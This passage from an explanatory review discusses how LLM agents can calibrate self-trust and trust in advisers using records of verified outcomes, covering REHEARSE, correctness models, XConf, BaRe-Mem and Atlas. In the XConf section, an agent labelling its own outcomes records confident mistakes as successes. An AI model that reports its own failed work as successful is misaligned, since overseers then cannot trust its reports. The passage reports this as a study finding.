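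The experiments cover peers' records, not the model's own, but the same split could help with self-trust. An agent could use its log to estimate its reliability on this kind of step before seeing the conflicting answer, which is close to what Elga's rule requires. A program would have to supply the verified outcomes, because an agent that judged its own past answers would repeat the problem of self-judged successes.

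### Four kinds of record

A developer who can't train the agent can keep a record for it. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model answers practice questions, then reads its marks on them before each new question. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses past results to build models that predict whether an answer is correct. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes XConf, which compares a new task with similar past ones. Feng and colleagues built BaRe-Mem along with their rule for break-even trust. It estimates how reliable the model and its advisers are on each question.

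| System | What it stores | Who checks the outcomes | How it uses the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| REHEARSE | Answers, confidence and scores from 50 practice questions | An answer key | Puts the whole record before every new question |
| Correctness models | Questions and answers from one or more models, marked right or wrong | Another model that sees the correct answers | Trains on the results, or puts the five most similar examples in the prompt |
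| XConf | Each task, the model's review of its work, its confidence, the outcome and a lesson | Answer keys, software tests, the task environment, or a model that sees the correct answer | Retrieves the 50 tasks most similar in content and stated confidence |
| BaRe-Mem | Numerical estimates of when each adviser, and the model itself, tends to be right | The test sets' correct answers in most experiments | Gives less attention to weaker advisers and decides whether to consult them |

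### Practice with scored confidence

REHEARSE scores its practice questions with a logarithmic rule. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 55 points if right and loses 87 if wrong. At 99% confidence, it earns 60 or loses 187. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore averages about 41 points if it states 90% and 35 if it states 99%.

REHEARSE lowered calibration error from 0.311 to 0.130 across four models and three sets of questions, but most of the improvement came from its use of step-by-step reasoning. Fang and colleagues found that the practice record alone lowered the error to 0.279, while step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.166. Reasoning also raised accuracy from 64% to 78%, and a model that answers more questions correctly becomes less overconfident even if its stated confidence stays the same.

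The effect of the record probably doesn't depend much on the scoring rule. Fang and colleagues tried an alternative that adds *c* − ¼ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule isn't strictly proper, although they say it is. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is (2*q* − 1)(*c* − ¼), so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating the highest confidence allowed. The two rules still gave almost the same calibration error. The record also includes the model's accuracy, its average confidence and whether it has been overconfident, and that information may matter more than the points.

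A longer record didn't always improve calibration. Extending it from 50 rounds to 100 raised Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error on one set of academic questions from 0.329 to 0.382. On school mathematics, 10 rounds worked better than 50. The extra rounds may have distracted the model from the pattern it needed to notice.

### Letting another model read the record

An agent may have no special advantage in judging its own reliability. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama's answers were right 78.2% of the time. A separate model can therefore read the sales agent's record and assess its answer. This also avoids the extra confidence that models tend to have in text from their own turns.

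A correctness model based on Qwen3-8B predicted Gemma 3 27B's correctness better when it was trained on the results of eight models than when it was trained only on Gemma's. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 83.6%, and AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.865. The improvement in AUROC is more informative because Gemma answered about 79% of the questions correctly, so predicting "correct" every time would have given nearly 79% accuracy.

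After training on academic questions, the correctness model ranked answers to trivia questions well, but its calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data lowered the error to 0.031. A developer who moves an agent from sales reports to payroll could likewise recalibrate the model with a modest number of verified payroll steps.

Putting past results in the prompt is simpler, but whether it helps depends on the model. Five similar examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in predicting Gemma's correctness from 80.7% to 83.3%. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't benefit.

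### Looking up similar experiences

XConf uses a record in two ways. Suppose the sales agent states 90% confidence in its currency conversion. XConf finds 50 similar tasks on which the agent was about as confident. The agent succeeded on 30 of them, so the first estimate is 60%. The agent then reads short descriptions of these cases, including the lessons, and revises its own estimate to, say, 70%. XConf averages the two estimates and reports 65%.

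With 50 cases, the first estimate is still fairly uncertain. A success rate of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if the cases are independent and comparable.

On AppWorld's everyday digital tasks, the confidence that four models stated at the end of their work had an average AUROC of 0.72, and XConf raised this to 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on AppWorld, but only from 0.794 to 0.796 on SWE-bench Verified's software repairs. Withholding the 10% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's AppWorld results with the lowest estimates raised its success rate from 80.5% for all results to 89.2% for those that remained.

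The amount and relevance of the record both mattered. With Claude on AppWorld, expanding the record from 100 cases to the full set raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.81. On reasoning tasks, choosing cases at random gave an AUROC of about 0.49, no better than chance. Replacing the model's own record with another model's lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six sets of tasks. This is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' result, because a different model can read the record even if the record should describe the agent.

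Independent checking mattered too. Labels from another model that agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time were a useful substitute for perfect labels. But when the agent labelled its own outcomes, XConf did worse than with no outcome labels at all. The agent mislabelled the cases where it had been confident and mistaken, so those errors were recorded as successes.

XConf's records describe completed tasks, so they show an agent's long-run reliability but not how much evidence its current streak provides. A developer could use XConf's estimate as the prior and update it on verified outcomes in the current episode. If the agent's model changes, the old cases become less and less representative of the current agent, and the developer should give them less weight.

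### Estimating when an adviser is worth consulting

BaRe-Mem estimates how reliable each source is on different kinds of question. It turns the central model's internal activations into a description of the question and of each proposed answer, then uses Bayesian regression to predict whether each source is right. Every source starts with a 50% estimated chance of being right. Each verified outcome raises or lowers that estimate, with a larger effect for similar questions.

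Feng and colleagues tested it with six advisers and replaced varying shares of their answers with plausible but wrong ones. The table shows how Qwen3-14B did on the harder tasks.

| Advisers' answers replaced | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy when it always consults | Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | Share of questions on which BaRe-Mem consults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
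| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

The model trusted itself more when the advice was worse, without a general instruction to be more confident. Verified feedback on under 1% of the questions (about 170) was enough for a clear improvement. In a separate test, a lead agent assigned parts of a task to different workers. It completed more tasks with BaRe-Mem than when it chose workers by their total past successes, probably because the totals didn't show which worker was good at which kind of question.

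BaRe-Mem may adapt slowly when reliability changes partway through. In the simplest case, with one source and identical questions, the *n*th outcome has a weight of about 1/(*n* + 1), so the 400th outcome moves the estimate by only about 0.25% of the gap between the expected and actual results. Discounting old outcomes would let it adapt faster. BaRe-Mem also needs a model's internal activations, which developers who use commercial models usually can't access.

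### Counting compared with fixed multipliers

An accurate record of outcomes can still produce too much confidence if the update rule is wrong. Atlas, a memory system described in *Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), updates its confidence in stored facts with fixed multipliers. Each confirmation multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.3, and each contradiction multiplies the confidence by 0.7. A fact that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.85 after one confirmation and 0.955 after two.

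| Confirmations or successes | Fixed multiplier | Counting from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.999997 | 0.917 |

Counting takes 21 successes to pass 0.955. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Atlas, because a fact is either true or false, and a few independent confirmations can settle which. But an agent's reliability is a rate, and two successes are weak evidence of whether that rate is 75% or 95%. A developer who applied Atlas's rule to an agent's self-trust would make the agent nearly certain of itself after five good steps.

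The multiplier also discards the amount of evidence behind an estimate. After either ten or 400 confirmations, one contradiction lowers confidence to 0.7, and the next confirmation raises it to 0.91. Counting confirmations and contradictions preserves the difference, but if reliability can shift, it also requires discounting older results or modeling how reliability changes.

Even for facts, the confirmations must be independent. Atlas approves a new fact if it isn't a duplicate, another model call accepts it, and it shares at least two significant keywords with the episode it came from. Facts with a confidence of 0.85 can enter the agent's instructions, so one confirmation is enough for a fact to get there.

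### Lessons that preserve bad luck

Some systems store written advice instead of counts, and one chance outcome can then affect many later decisions. Nakayashiki tested this with 256 simulated tasks. Each task had a log of 180 to 365 past runs of two tools. One tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read the result of one more run and wrote a lesson for memory. In a new session, the same model saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

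One more failure should hardly affect that choice. If a tool has succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 90% to 89.7%. Yet, as described earlier, a lesson written after such a failure made models more likely to choose the worse tool.

Lucky successes had much less effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, Nakayashiki attributed a change of only 0.2 percentage points to the lesson. This suggests that a single lucky result may be less likely than a single unlucky one to lead an agent to write harmful advice. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent writes a new lesson after each of 39 successes. The lessons were also about tools, not the agent's own reasoning.

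Bad luck affected the later choices of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models, in one case by 35 percentage points. The effect was below 10 points for the three Claude models and two GPT models.

Better instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. When the prompt told models to judge whether the decision had been sound before its outcome was known, they chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time after a chance failure, compared with 11.6% under the original instructions. Another prompt, which gave the same instructions after successes and failures and let the model write that nothing needed to change, lowered the figure to 3.1%. Neither prompt met the study's standard for reducing harm in every model. The tests used only failures that didn't signal a real change, so a model that learned to dismiss isolated failures might miss the first sign of a broken tool.

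### Prompts and reliability labels

The easiest intervention is to tell the agent to verify what its tools return. Yang and colleagues found that such prompts made agents less likely to adopt wrong content from search, sub-agents and code executors, while largely preserving accuracy when the outputs were right. These prompts gave the best overall balance. Labeling search results as high or low reliability also helped. The "low" label reduced adoption in every model they tested, but agents still adopted some of the wrong content.

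More technical changes were less dependable. The training methods Yang and colleagues tried gave limited gains. Altering a model's internal activations sometimes helped but could lower accuracy if the change was too strong.

When a tool is usually right, a verification prompt can lower overall accuracy even if it rarely causes errors on correct outputs. Suppose the prompt fixes 30% of the answers that wrong outputs would have made wrong, but causes errors in 2% of the answers that correct outputs would have made right. It raises overall accuracy only if the tool is wrong more than about 6% of the time. Reliability labels can also do harm, since labelling a good source "low" would make the agent reject good evidence. Labels should come from verified records and change when those records change.

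### What to remove and what to keep

Trimming the context can protect an agent from self-conditioning and from the shorter reasoning that long histories cause. But Mirtaheri and colleagues found that earlier attempts can also hold useful information about a task. Deleting all of them would remove that information along with the errors.

Summaries have mixed results. In Epistemic Context Learning, replacing the raw history with a short profile of each peer made the model more accurate. In XConf, the first attempts to condense past cases into general patterns did no better than keeping the cases themselves. A summary works best when its writer knows what decision it will be used for, but the sales agent can't know at step 12 which detail it will need at step 40.

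One solution is to keep the full log outside the context and give the agent a short table of outcomes, with a tool for looking up the details. The surrounding program should fill in the table from independent checks, so that the agent's own claims of success don't enter as evidence. For the sales agent, it might look like this:

| Kind of step | Verified successes | Verified failures | Marked done by the agent only |
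|---|---|---|---|
| Loading orders | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Repairing dates | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching customers to regions | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Adding subtotals | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Converting currencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program would list the $430,000 difference separately as an unresolved conflict. It would also note which successes needed retries or a tool's help, and reset the relevant counts if the model or data format changed. The table would still be short at step 400, and at step 40 it would show the agent that none of its 28 verified successes was a currency conversion.
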